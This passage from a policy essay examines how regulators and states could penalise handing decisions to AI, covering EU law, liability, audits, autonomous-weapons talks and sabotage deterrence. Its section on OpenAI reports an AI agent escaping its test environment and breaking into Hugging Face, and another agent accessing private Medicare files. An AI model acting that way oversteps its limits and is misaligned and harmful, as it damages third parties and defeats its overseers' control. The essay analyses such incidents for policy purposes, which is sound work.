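|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act fine | A regulator that inspects the firm's records | The firm that supplies or uses the system | Appoint an overseer who never objects |
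| GDPR fine | The person affected, or a data protection authority | The firm that makes the decision | Have an employee confirm each decision |
| California's ban on AI-only firing | The dismissed worker | The employer | Have a manager confirm each dismissal |
| Damages | The injured person | The firm or its insurer | Spread the harm thinly, or hold few assets |
| Insurance exclusion | The insurer, when it sells the policy or receives a claim | The firm, or a victim whom it cannot compensate | Describe the system as advisory |
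| Outside audit | The auditor | The firm, through fees and lost business | Choose a lenient auditor, or claim that the rule doesn't apply |
| Rules on directors | The company registry or a court | The company and its directors | Appoint a person who follows the AI system |

The EU AI Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaches of its rules on high-risk systems, which include those used for hiring, dismissal and lending. A firm that uses such a system must assign people with the necessary competence, training and authority to oversee it. A norm against delegation would require more, because in most cases the Act lets a firm leave decisions to the AI system as long as a person can stop it.

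The oversight duty was due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that came into force that July postponed it to December 2027 for most stand-alone systems and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Firms can use the delay to train reviewers, but they can also use it to reorganise around AI, which would make the duty more expensive to meet and give them more reason to lobby against it.

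The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions, such as when the person has given explicit consent. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover. Because the right covers only decisions based "solely" on automation, a firm can try to evade it by having an employee confirm whatever the system decides. California's 2026 ban on AI-only firing decisions has the same weakness.

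A norm against delegation needs courts to ask who had real authority over a decision, not just who formally made it, and two European courts did so in 2023. In April, an Amsterdam appeal court considered drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated after its software flagged possible fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found their part in the decisions little more than symbolic. In December, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that SCHUFA, a German agency that calculates credit scores automatically, itself makes an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score in deciding whether to grant a contract. In both cases, someone affected had to go to court before the question was examined.

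### Liability and insurance

Injured people, rather than a regulator, must claim damages. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay about 800 Canadian dollars to a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

Ordinary agency law could encourage firms to control their AI systems less in order to reduce their liability, because whether someone is liable for an agent's wrongs depends partly on how much control she has over the agent. Kolt prefers to divide liability among developers, firms that deploy AI and users, according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to remedy it. He also points to an existing rule that makes people liable for negligently choosing, training or supervising an agent. A similar rule for AI would make a lack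 of review a reason for liability instead of an excuse.

That rule covers only foreseeable harm, and Kolt doubts that this limit suits systems whose behaviour is hard to predict. He also warns that if specialised AI agents are held to a higher standard than general ones, large developers might stop building them and leave them to companies with fewer resources and less reliable products.

Liability works best when a few people suffer large losses. If the harm is spread over many people, none of them may lose enough to justify hiring a lawyer, so the firm may pay nothing unless the victims can sue together. Liability also deters a firm less when damages exceed its assets, since a firm with assets of 5 can lose at most 5 even if it owes 50.

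Insurance can weaken liability further, because the insurer pays instead of the firm. Some American insurers have begun to withdraw this protection. Since January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for the industry, has offered insurers clauses that stop general liability policies from covering harm caused by generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion that covers any use of AI. A firm without cover has more reason to be careful, but its victims may get nothing if it cannot pay. An exclusion for any use of AI also applies equally to a firm whose staff check every decision and one whose staff check none. Insurers would strengthen a norm against delegation more if they charged less to firms that could prove their reviewers read the files.

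### Auditors and directors

Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission a yearly outside audit for bias and publish the results. In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found that 18 had posted an audit. The other 373 may not have broken the law, because it applies only if the tool substantially assists or replaces human discretion. Employers judge for themselves whether theirs does, so they can avoid the audit by claiming that a human decides.

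New York's state comptroller examined the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible agency had found one breach among 32 companies, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential breaches among the same companies. If all 17 were real, the agency had detected about 6 per cent of them. At that rate, a fine of 3 per cent of turnover would deter only gains below about 0.18 per cent of turnover, and the city's fines are far smaller.

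Leading AI companies accepted outside auditors, internal controls and a board committee in the White House accord of September 2026. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so for now a company that ignores it risks mainly embarrassment. It may make later legislation easier by establishing what auditors should look at.

Company law in Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, already requires every director to be a natural person, and British law requires at least one to be. British directors must also exercise independent judgement. These rules ensure that somebody has formal authority and can be sued, but a director can still approve whatever an AI system recommends. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has described a more radical way round them. He thinks the founding agreement of an American limited liability company could bind it to follow a piece of software,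 and its human members could then leave.

### Finding delegation behind a signature

A regulator that wants to know whether a bank's staff really decide on loans can start with the bank's records. AI agents can produce detailed logs automatically, which makes them in some ways easier to inspect than human employees. Kolt describes proposals to track agents' activity in real time and to give them identifiers, so that others can tell when an AI system has taken part in a transaction. These methods reveal what the system did, but it is harder to find out what the person who signed off on the loan did.

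A regulator can check how often reviewers reject the system's proposals, but a low rate could mean either that reviewers aren't checking or that the system makes few errors. Suppose 2 per cent of a system's proposals are wrong, and a careful reviewer rejects exactly those. That reviewer has a 13 per cent chance of approving everything in a batch of 100, but only about a 0.03 per cent chance in a batch of 400, so approving all 400 is much more suspicious. But once staff know that the regulator counts rejections, they can reject a few files at random. They can also leave each file open for ten minutes without reading it.

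Planted errors are harder to evade. An auditor could slip 50 loan applications with serious mistakes into a bank's queue, each with a recommendation to approve. A reviewer who reads carefully might catch 40. One who opens one file in twenty would catch two or three at most, and one who rejects 2 per cent at random would catch about one. The auditor would need the power to insert files without warning the staff, and cases with a clearly right answer. The right answer is clearer for a loan application with forged income than for a dismissal on which sensible managers would disagree.

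Mistakes by the auditor matter as well. If firms with careful reviewers also face a chance *q* of an undeserved fine, complying no longer protects them completely. The condition becomes

(*p* − *q*)*F* > *g*.

Suppose a firm that hands decisions to AI has a 10 per cent chance (*p*) of being fined, a firm that doesn't has a 4 per cent chance (*q*), and the fine is 3 per cent of turnover. Delegating then raises a firm's expected fine by 0.18 per cent of turnover, so the penalty deters only firms that would gain less than that by delegating. A regulator that fines more firms on weak evidence may raise *p* and *q* together and so deter no more firms than before.

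Better measures of human influence on decisions might help. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) proposes three, based on social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups decide: the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and who belongs to those minimal coalitions. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle a matter by agreeing, and minimal if losing any one member would end that power.

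A three-officer loan committee that decides by majority has three minimal coalitions, one for each pair. If an AI system replaces one officer, each minimal coalition still has two members, but two of the three now include the system. If copies of the same system replace two officers and always agree, they settle every application. The coalitions are still the same size, so their membership has to be measured too.

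Moon and Boudreaux identify an end state in which a single minimal coalition decides everything. They recommend that organisations track the human share of these coalitions over time and check whether they could still restore human decisions. They also suggest that policymakers consider minimum levels of human participation for high-stakes matters. A regulator could, for example, require every minimal coalition to include a person.

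An officer who signs without reading still belongs to the coalition on paper, so the metrics would be useful as evidence only if they described who can change the outcome in practice. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux suggests looking at how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and whether a system handles one task or many. A regulator would need the legal power to collect this data regularly and in the same form from every firm. It would also need a test, such as planting errors, to interpret the override rate.

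An AI system can also gain real authority by choosing which options people see. Boudreaux calls this agenda control and considers it practically invisible. To detect it, firms would have to keep the discarded options, and someone would have to sample them and judge whether a person would have kept them. RAND researchers are still developing "agency audits" to assess how a new AI model might affect human decision-making, so the audits' metrics are not yet ready for use in court.

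### Whether people blame a firm less when a machine decides

Regulators often depend on complaints, and juries and politicians influence the size of penalties. If people are less angry about a machine's decision than about a person's, both *p* and *F* may fall.

*Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012) tested how delegation affects punishment between people. One member of a group of four could give everyone 5 points, or give herself and a partner 9 each and the other two 1 each. She could also leave the choice to her partner. One of the two recipients could then pay 1 point to take up to 7 points from the others. When a partner chose the unfair split, recipients mainly punished the partner and largely spared the person who had delegated. Participants anticipated this, and wanting to avoid punishment was a strong motive for delegating.

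*Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) reports a laboratory experiment in which decision-makers escaped punishment more easily by delegating to a machine than by delegating to another person. One might expect the opposite, since a machine can't absorb the punishment in the delegator's place.

*Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination* (Bigman et al., 2023) reports eight studies about sex discrimination in hiring. Participants were less outraged when an algorithm had discriminated than when a person had, mainly because they did not think the algorithm was prejudiced. They were also less inclined to hold the company liable. A firm that delegates decisions to an algorithm may therefore face less public anger as well as lower costs.

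People may also behave worse when they delegate. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour*, paid participants according to the die rolls they reported. About 95 per cent were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When they could instead set a machine a general goal between maximum accuracy and maximum profit, without having to tell it to lie, only 12 to 16 per cent were honest. A law that punishes managers only for what they ordered would miss this kind of misconduct.

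These experiments suggest that victims may blame delegators too little, but they all involve a bad outcome or a lie. They don't show whether people would condemn a firm that delegates a decision and gets it right, as a norm against delegation would require.

### What OpenAI has paid for its agents' break-ins

An incident at OpenAI is a test case for how sanctions work in practice. In July 2026 the company was testing how well an AI agent could exploit security flaws when the agent escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. DeBardeleben reports that Hugging Face later reconstructed roughly 17,600 actions over several days. No human directed each step, but OpenAI had told the agent to pursue advanced attacks, reduced its tendency to refuse them and relied on containment that failed. DeBardeleben objects to saying that the agent "went rogue", because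 it was still pursuing the goal OpenAI had given it.

Officials reacted quickly. By 4 August, attorneys general from 15 states had told OpenAI to preserve its records of the breach (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). Alabama opened an investigation later that month (Reuters, 2026, *US State Launches Probe into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach*). California sued on 16 November, seeking a court order that would make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones (Associated Press, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*). OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

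California is also seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). The total depends on what counts as a violation. *Calif. Sues OpenAI Over AI Agents' Attacks During Testing* (Grande, 2026) reports that the complaint alleges at least 80 other cyber incidents involving OpenAI's agents. If each incident, including the one at Hugging Face, were one violation, the penalty for 81 would be about $200,000, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. If each of the 17,600 actions against Hugging Face counted as a violation, the penalty would be $44 million.

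Making a firm give up only the profits it gained would not be enough to deter it alone, because the firm would still expect to profit unless a regulator was certain to catch it. The court orders might matter more, since OpenAI would have to pay for monitoring and secure test environments for as long as the orders applied.

By mid-November these cases had produced demands, investigations and a lawsuit, but no reported fine. Forlini (2026), in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*, reported in August that damage to OpenAI's reputation was costing the company millions. OpenAI also said that it would slow the development of its models while it overhauled its research and training systems. It may have chosen to slow down partly to avoid stricter regulation, so the threat of penalties could have had an effect before anyone imposed one.

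OpenAI has been penalized even less in Australia. In June 2026 one of its agents, while collecting public health data, accessed private files on a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance system. Associated Press' *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026) reports that in September the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said an inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges. According to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, the agent had broken no current law. The federal police had not begun an investigation, because nobody had formally reported a crime, and OpenAI was not expected to face consequences.

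The government learned of the breach from OpenAI, which noticed it in August and reported it on 10 September by email to a general address. According to ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*, OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged at a parliamentary hearing that reporting such incidents was voluntary. They said they would welcome a duty to report.

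Australia now plans to introduce such a duty and a new regulator, and may also create a new crime. Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile* describes an offence that would apply when a model does harm and the company that developed it failed to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm. Prosecutors would not have to show that anyone ordered the harm, which would close the gap that the die-roll experiment exposed.

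Firms that report breaches promptly would receive some protection from penalties. How much they need depends on the chance that the government would otherwise find out. Suppose the fine for a breach is 100 and the government discovers one hidden breach in ten. Staying silent has an expected cost of 10, so cutting the fine to 50 for firms that report would not persuade them. The government would have to cut it below 10, or keep it at 50 and raise the penalty for a concealed breach above 500. A generous discount improves detection but reduces the incentive to prevent breaches.

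All these measures respond to harm, or to poor precautions against it. Nobody accused OpenAI of letting an AI system make a decision that belonged to a person. If the agent had made just as many decisions without human approval but stayed in its test environment, no attorney general would have objected. When a bank's AI system decides loan applications accurately and its officers sign the files without reading them, there is no victim like Hugging Face to report it. Sanctions for harm can make firms delegate more carefully, but they don't give careful firms a reason to stop delegating.

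### Moving to a laxer country

A firm that faces a high expected penalty can also move its business elsewhere. Let *m* be the cost of moving, including any customers it loses. The firm complies only if both *pF* and *m* are greater than *g*. Suppose delegation is worth 0.5 per cent of turnover, the expected penalty is 0.6 per cent and moving costs 0.2 per cent. The penalty would stop the firm from delegating where it is, but the firm does better to move, and a higher fine would not change that.

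Governments can raise *m* by applying their rules to everyone who serves their residents. The EU AI Act covers foreign firms if people in the EU use what their systems produce, so a bank that lends in Germany cannot escape it by moving its servers abroad. These rules protect customers better than workers. A clothing company could move its factories abroad, let an AI system decide whom to dismiss there, and keep selling clothes in Germany.

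Collecting a fine is harder if the firm has no assets in the country. In 2024 the Dutch data protection authority fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, €30.5 million. Clearview answered that it had no place of business in the EU and called the decision unenforceable. Excluding such a firm from the market works only if the country can manage without its products. Richard Marles, Australia's defence minister, argued after the Medicare breach that the country could not avoid AI and had to engage with the leading companies. A government in that position may hesitate to impose penalties that would drive those companies out.

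## Sanctions on states that hand decisions to AI

If a government lets AI systems choose military targets or decide who gets a pension, only other states can penalise it, and they would first have to agree on what counts as an offence. They have come closest to agreeing on autonomous weapons, which they have discussed at the United Nations for more than a decade.

### The Geneva talks of November 2026

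The discussions take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. They hold a review conference every five years, and the seventh opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026.

In October the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament, voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call for negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons. The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into 'procedural impasse'* lists the five opponents as the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea. China, Iran and Saudi Arabia were among those that abstained. The United States had voted for a milder resolution in 2024.

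Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), a summary of Guardian reporting, describes a plan that Ireland and 49 other states put forward before the conference. Human Rights Watch (2026) and other campaigners also wanted a protocol within a year. The United States proposed five more years of expert work on a non-binding text.

| Proposal | Timetable | Legally binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Ireland and 49 other states | 25 days of talks in 2027, then a draft protocol | Yes |
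| Text with majority support early in the conference | Negotiations to finish by 2028 | Yes |
| United States | Five years | No |
| Mandate the conference adopted | Two years, 2027 and 2028 | Undecided |

Russia held up the conference on its first day by refusing to accept the agenda. It wanted observers, who include the European Union and campaign groups, to speak only at the end of the session. No other state backed this demand, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*.

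The majority then gave way over the wording of the mandate. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the last night from a treaty supporter's viewpoint. At about two in the morning, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" was gone, and the conference ended just before five.

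Under the adopted mandate, a group of government experts will work on an instrument through 2027 and 2028, again by consensus, and recommend in 2028 whether it should be binding. A News reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. The ICRC called the mandate a missed opportunity.

IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), relaying the Washington Post, reports that in September the US and Russia forced the removal of a requirement for humans to review targets selected by AI. This was the most relevant loss for a norm against delegation, because the clause would have kept a human decision between the AI's choice of target and the attack.

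No penalty exists for a state that delegates such decisions, because the CCW has no protocol on autonomous weapons and no body that can punish a member. The CCW's amended protocol on mines does require members to punish individuals who wilfully kill civilians in breach of its rules, so a protocol on autonomous weapons could contain a similar requirement. The existing law of war applies to autonomous weapons and forbids attacks on civilians whether a soldier or a machine chose the target, but it has no specific rule that a human must choose.

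### Why some governments oppose a treaty

The American government says that new law on autonomous weapons is unnecessary because the existing law of war covers them. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) quotes the working paper that the United States submitted on 4 November. In it, the United States argues that non-binding rules are quicker to adopt and easier to update as technology changes, and that they avoid a situation in which some countries fight under a treaty and others do not. It adds that autonomy can reduce the risk to civilians and that nobody has established that autonomous weapons are inherently indiscriminate.

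An earlier American paper, *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies*, developed this last point. One of its examples is a munition that deactivates itself so that it cannot kill a passer-by years later. If autonomous weapons kill fewer civilians, the case for prohibiting them weakens, even if other states could enforce the prohibition well. But the munition example does not support every kind of delegation, because a mine that switches itself off is safer even if a person decides where and when to lay it.

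According to Breaking Defense (2023), the United States also feared that a treaty would handicap the countries that complied while others ignored it. This is close to the pessimist's argument about delegation. A large enough penalty on violators would answer the objection, but the United States has not proposed one.

Russia has argued for years that existing law is sufficient and that states lack an agreed definition of the weapons they want to regulate. In Geneva, its delegation reportedly said it had no instructions to agree to negotiations of any kind. China's position is less clear. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, a French researcher quoted by The Straits Times, calls it "carefully cultivated ambiguity".

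A government can oppose a treaty and still want humans to make some decisions. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not specify those levels. A government may prefer to set them itself and change them during a war.

### What other states could do to a violator

States can punish each other without a treaty. A group of them could declare that a human must approve every attack on people, and then penalise governments that disagreed. The penalty would have to harm the target more than delegating benefited it, and harm the punishers little enough for them to keep it up. It should also fall only on states that delegate, and end once people are making the decisions again.

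| Penalty | Cost to the target | Cost to the punisher | Fit to the offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade sanctions | Large if it depends on the punisher's market | Lost trade and counter-sanctions | Loose, but punishers can lift them |
| Limits on chip exports | Slower progress in most uses of AI | Lost sales | Poor, since AI that only advises also needs chips |
| Exclusion from an alliance or club | Lost protection, technology or trade | A weaker alliance | Good if membership requires human decisions |
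| Prosecution of commanders | Severe for a few people, but unlikely | Mainly political | Poor under present law |
| Sabotage | A lost data centre or training run | A risk of war | Poor for routine delegation |

### Trade sanctions and chips

*Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007) judged trade sanctions at least partly successful in 34 per cent of 204 cases since the First World War. They did best when the state imposing them wanted a modest change of policy, succeeding about half the time. When it wanted to weaken the target's military power, they succeeded in roughly three cases in ten. A government that regards autonomous weapons as essential to its defence would probably see a demand to give them up as an attempt to weaken its military power.

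These figures may overstate how often sanctions work. The political scientist Robert Pape re-examined 40 successes claimed in an earlier edition and accepted only five, mostly because he thought that force or some other cause explained the rest. The figures may also understate what sanctions can do, because they leave out governments that gave in to a threat before any sanctions were imposed, as Daniel Drezner pointed out in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (2003). Likewise, the most successful penalties behind a norm on AI might be threats that never had to be carried out.

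Chip controls need fewer participants than a trade embargo because only a few companies make the most advanced chips and the machines that produce them. Most of these companies are in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, and in 2023 Japan and the Netherlands tightened their own controls on chipmaking equipment.

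Those measures were expensive for the countries that took them. After Washington required a licence for a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, the company took a charge of $4.5 billion in one quarter of 2025. That December President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell a more powerful chip to approved Chinese customers, with the American government taking 25 per cent of the proceeds. The target of a penalty can't expect it to last if the government that imposed it will exchange it for revenue.

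The target can also retaliate. In October 2025 China announced broad controls on exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets, motors and weapons. Within weeks China and the United States each suspended some of their restrictions for a year. Smuggling further weakens sanctions. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in a report for the Center for a New American Security, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China in 2024.

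Chip controls are poorly suited to punishing states that hand decisions to AI. The United States introduced them to slow China's military and technological progress, and never offered to lift them if Chinese officials and officers made decisions themselves. A ministry also needs much the same chips whether its AI system advises officials or replaces them. Many autonomous weapons need very little computing power. In 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence reported finding a small Nvidia computer, of a kind sold for robots, in a Russian drone that could search for targets by itself. Restricting the largest chips would hardly affect such a drone.

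### Alliances and clubs

*Outcasting* (Hathaway and Shapiro, 2011) describes a way to enforce international law without force, in which states deny a violator the benefits of cooperation. The World Trade Organization has no police, for example, but it can authorise an injured member to withdraw trade concessions from the member that broke the rules. Outcasting hurts a state only if it values the benefits it loses. North Korea, which already trades with few countries, would lose little if it were excluded from another agreement.

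The United States tried something similar on an ally in 2019, when it removed Turkey from the programme that builds the F-35 fighter for taking delivery of a Russian air-defence system. Pentagon officials estimated that Turkish companies would lose more than $9 billion in future work, many times the $500 million to $600 million it would cost the United States to find other suppliers. Turkey still kept the Russian missiles. It had bought them partly to depend less on its allies, and exclusion from one of their programmes did not change that aim.

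An alliance could exclude members that let AI systems choose human targets, but it would lose their forces. NATO's founding treaty has no procedure for expelling a member. The allies could more easily withhold a particular benefit, such as shared intelligence or joint purchases, and offer to restore it once the member had a human approve each attack. That would fit the offence better than a general trade sanction.

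In *Climate Clubs*, William Nordhaus (2015) worked out how a larger club might operate. Each country would rather let others pay for cutting emissions, much as each would rather let others punish delegation. In his model, no large group of countries reduces emissions by much unless it can penalise outsiders. But if members cut emissions and put a small tariff on all imports from countries outside the club, most countries are better off joining. To apply the tariff, members only need to know which countries belong to the club, and don't have to prove that a particular outsider caused a particular harm.

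The effectiveness of a club against delegation would depend heavily on its size. Suppose a country gains 0.4 per cent of its national income by letting AI systems make decisions, and loses 0.1 per cent for every tenth of its foreign trade that the club penalises. If club members account for half its trade, staying out costs 0.5 per cent, so it joins. If they account for only 30 per cent, staying out costs 0.3 per cent, so it keeps delegating. Each new member raises the cost of staying out, but the founders bear the cost of their own tariffs while the club is still too small to persuade others to join.

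The United States and China could keep the club below that size by staying out, because so many countries trade heavily with them. They could also threaten its members with tariffs of their own. A uniform tariff on outsiders would also probably break the World Trade Organization's rule that members treat one another equally. Nordhaus accepts that his climate club would require changes to trade law.

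Compliance would be harder to check than in a climate club. A climate club can estimate a country's emissions from the fuel it burns, but two drones with the same hardware may differ only in whether their software waits for an operator's approval. A member could also keep its trading privileges by giving every drone an operator who approves every request without reviewing it.

### Prosecuting commanders

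Unlike a tariff, criminal law could punish the people who choose to delegate. The statute of the International Criminal Court makes a commander responsible for crimes by forces under his effective control if he knew or should have known of them and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. But a weapon is not a member of his forces and cannot commit a crime, so prosecutors would usually have to show that the commander himself meant to attack civilians.

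Suppose a commander releases a swarm of drones to hunt tanks, and one of them destroys a school bus. If he neither wanted this nor knew it would happen, a court may be unable to convict anyone. *Mind the Gap*, a 2015 report from Human Rights Watch, argued that fully autonomous weapons would leave no one responsible for many unlawful killings. In *War Torts* (2016), the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposed that states should pay for serious violations by their autonomous weapons, even if nobody intended them. A treasury that had to compensate victims would have a reason to question military purchases.

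Both forms of responsibility depend on harm. If the drones destroy only tanks, there is no crime, even though no person chose any of the targets. To punish delegation itself, states would have to make it a crime to release a weapon that selects people as targets without human approval. The court's statute sets a precedent by listing the use of poison gas as a war crime, and members added blinding lasers to the list in 2017. But such additions apply only to members that accept them, and the United States, Russia, China and Israel are not members.

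Even a charge under existing law may go unenforced. The International Criminal Court issued a warrant for President Putin in March 2023 over the deportation of Ukrainian children. The warrant limits where he can travel, but Mongolia, a member of the court, did not arrest him when he visited in September 2024. In 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on the court's prosecutor and several of its judges, who may lose access to their bank accounts as a result.

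### The threat of sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, describe a much harsher penalty. They expect that a state about to build AI far more capable than any human would alarm its rivals, because it might use the AI to dominate them or lose control of it. The rivals would therefore try to disable the project. They could begin with spying and covert interference with the AI's training, then launch cyberattacks on data centres or power stations, and finally bomb the data centres. Since every great power could do this to the others, none could expect to build such an AI without interference.

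The paper calls this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and says the great powers are largely in it already. To make the threat more stable, it recommends that governments tell each other how they would respond to particular actions, and that they build data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

Unlike matching, sabotage takes away what the violator hoped to gain. A believable threat of sabotage would provide a deterrent that seemed to be missing for AI.

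Critics doubt that the threat of retaliation is believable. In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of RAND question the comparison with nuclear deterrence. A government knows when nuclear weapons have hit it, but it would have to attack an AI rival before the rival succeeded, relying on intelligence about how close the rival was. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold points out that spies who count chips and data centres may miss an advance in software. *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls for a line that both sides understand and whose crossing rivals can detect in time to respond.

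Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), which compares the scheme with the alternatives without claiming that it is safe. A threat can also deter when it is uncertain. If a project costs $100 billion and has a one-in-three chance of being sabotaged, its backers have a reason to consider an agreement. But the same uncertainty might encourage them to hide the project or defend it with weapons.

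The threat to attack data centres is poorly suited to routine delegation, whatever its merits against a bid for dominance. Suppose an attack carries a 2 per cent chance of starting a war that would do the attacker 1,000 units of harm, so the expected harm is 20 units. A state may reasonably accept that to avoid domination, if domination would do it 500 units of harm. It makes no sense to accept it because a foreign ministry has let an AI system decide on visas, if this does the attacker 1 unit of harm a year. Routine delegation also spreads from office to office, often on commercial servers that hospitals and shops also use, so a saboteur has no single building to disable and no final moment before which he must act.

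Autonomous weapons fall between the two. An enemy may well attack a drone factory during a war, whether or not the drones choose their own targets. In peacetime, hardly any government would bomb a foreign factory over a software setting that lets its drones do so.

### When the strongest states delegate most

The size of states partly determines how serious the enforcement problem between them is. Suppose a country loses 4 units of welfare by imposing a sanction that would make the world 100 units better off. A country that receives a hundredth of this benefit gains 1 and leaves the job to others. A great power that receives a tenth gains 10, so it would be willing to act alone. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), Mancur Olson described how a group can obtain a common good if one member gains enough from it to provide it alone.

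For delegation to AI, the large member is likely to be a delegator itself. If the great power values its own AI decision-making at 8 and has to give it up to demand the same of others, it loses 2 by enforcing the norm. The United States, China and Russia have the armies, markets or technology to impose a serious penalty. But all three are adding autonomous functions to their weapons, and none voted in October for negotiations on rules. Each is also a permanent member of the Security Council and can veto its sanctions.

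A powerful state can sometimes enforce a rule that it doesn't obey. The United States, Russia and China all have nuclear weapons, yet between 2006 and 2017 they voted repeatedly for sanctions on North Korea over its nuclear programme. Each gained from keeping the number of nuclear powers small. They might agree to keep autonomous weapons away from armed groups or smaller states while using such weapons themselves. That would protect some people, but it would not be a norm against delegating decisions to AI, since the states with the most decisions to delegate would be exempt. Such an agreement also might not last. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored the sanctions on North Korea.

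The states that want binding rules include France, Germany, Italy and Brazil, and they have some leverage. The European Union, for example, could bar foreign companies that make autonomous weapons from its large market. But many European governments rely on the United States for their defence and on American companies for their AI, so a trade sanction against the United States could harm them more than the norm would benefit them. They could more easily punish smaller states that delegate authority to AI, but this would leave the largest ones unpunished.

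States that support a treaty could also write one without the objectors, as governments did with landmines. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counts more than 70 states that are ready to negotiate from the experts' text, 66 of them parties to the CCW. The General Assembly decides by majority, so no single state could stop negotiations there. The treaty would give its members a common definition of the offence, which any club or court would need, but it could not penalize states that did not join.

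### Whether citizens would object

A government that expects no punishment from abroad may still fear its own voters. Most people oppose autonomous weapons when pollsters ask about them in general terms. In an Ipsos survey in 28 countries around the end of 2020, 62 per cent opposed their use and 21 per cent supported it.

Opposition to autonomous weapons seems to weaken when people learn that a rival is developing them. Michael Horowitz's *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate* (2016) reports two survey experiments in the United States that randomly varied what respondents read about the circumstances. Those who read that other countries or armed groups were developing autonomous weapons were significantly more willing for the United States to develop them too.

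In August 2018, the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, asked 2,000 American internet users about the same thing more directly. One question was about developing AI for warfare in general, and the other was about developing it if adversaries were already doing so.

| Should the United States develop AI for warfare? | Yes | No | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| In general | 30% | 39% | 32% |
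| If adversaries already are | 45% | 25% | 30% |

Among those with an opinion, support rose from 43 to 64 per cent. The same people answered both questions, so the poll was not an experiment, and they may have felt that the second question invited a different answer. "AI for warfare" also covers far more than weapons that choose their targets. But the poll agrees with Horowitz's results, in which respondents did not see the alternative version.

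If these findings still hold, voters are least likely to punish their government for delegating when a rival has already done so. They would then punish a leader for going first and perhaps also for refusing to follow. People behaved similarly in the laboratory games, where many contributed only as long as they thought that others did. The first breach matters more as a result, because it would change opinion in other countries as well as the military balance.

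Beliefs about reliability affect public opinion, as does fear of rivals. In *Algorithmic Aversion?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues found that Americans' attitudes to autonomous weapons depended significantly on whether they believed these weapons made more errors than weapons under human control. A public that objects mainly to errors may stop objecting once the weapons improve. Such a public would support a norm against unreliable weapons more than one that reserves the decision for people.

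### A company that refused, and lost its customer

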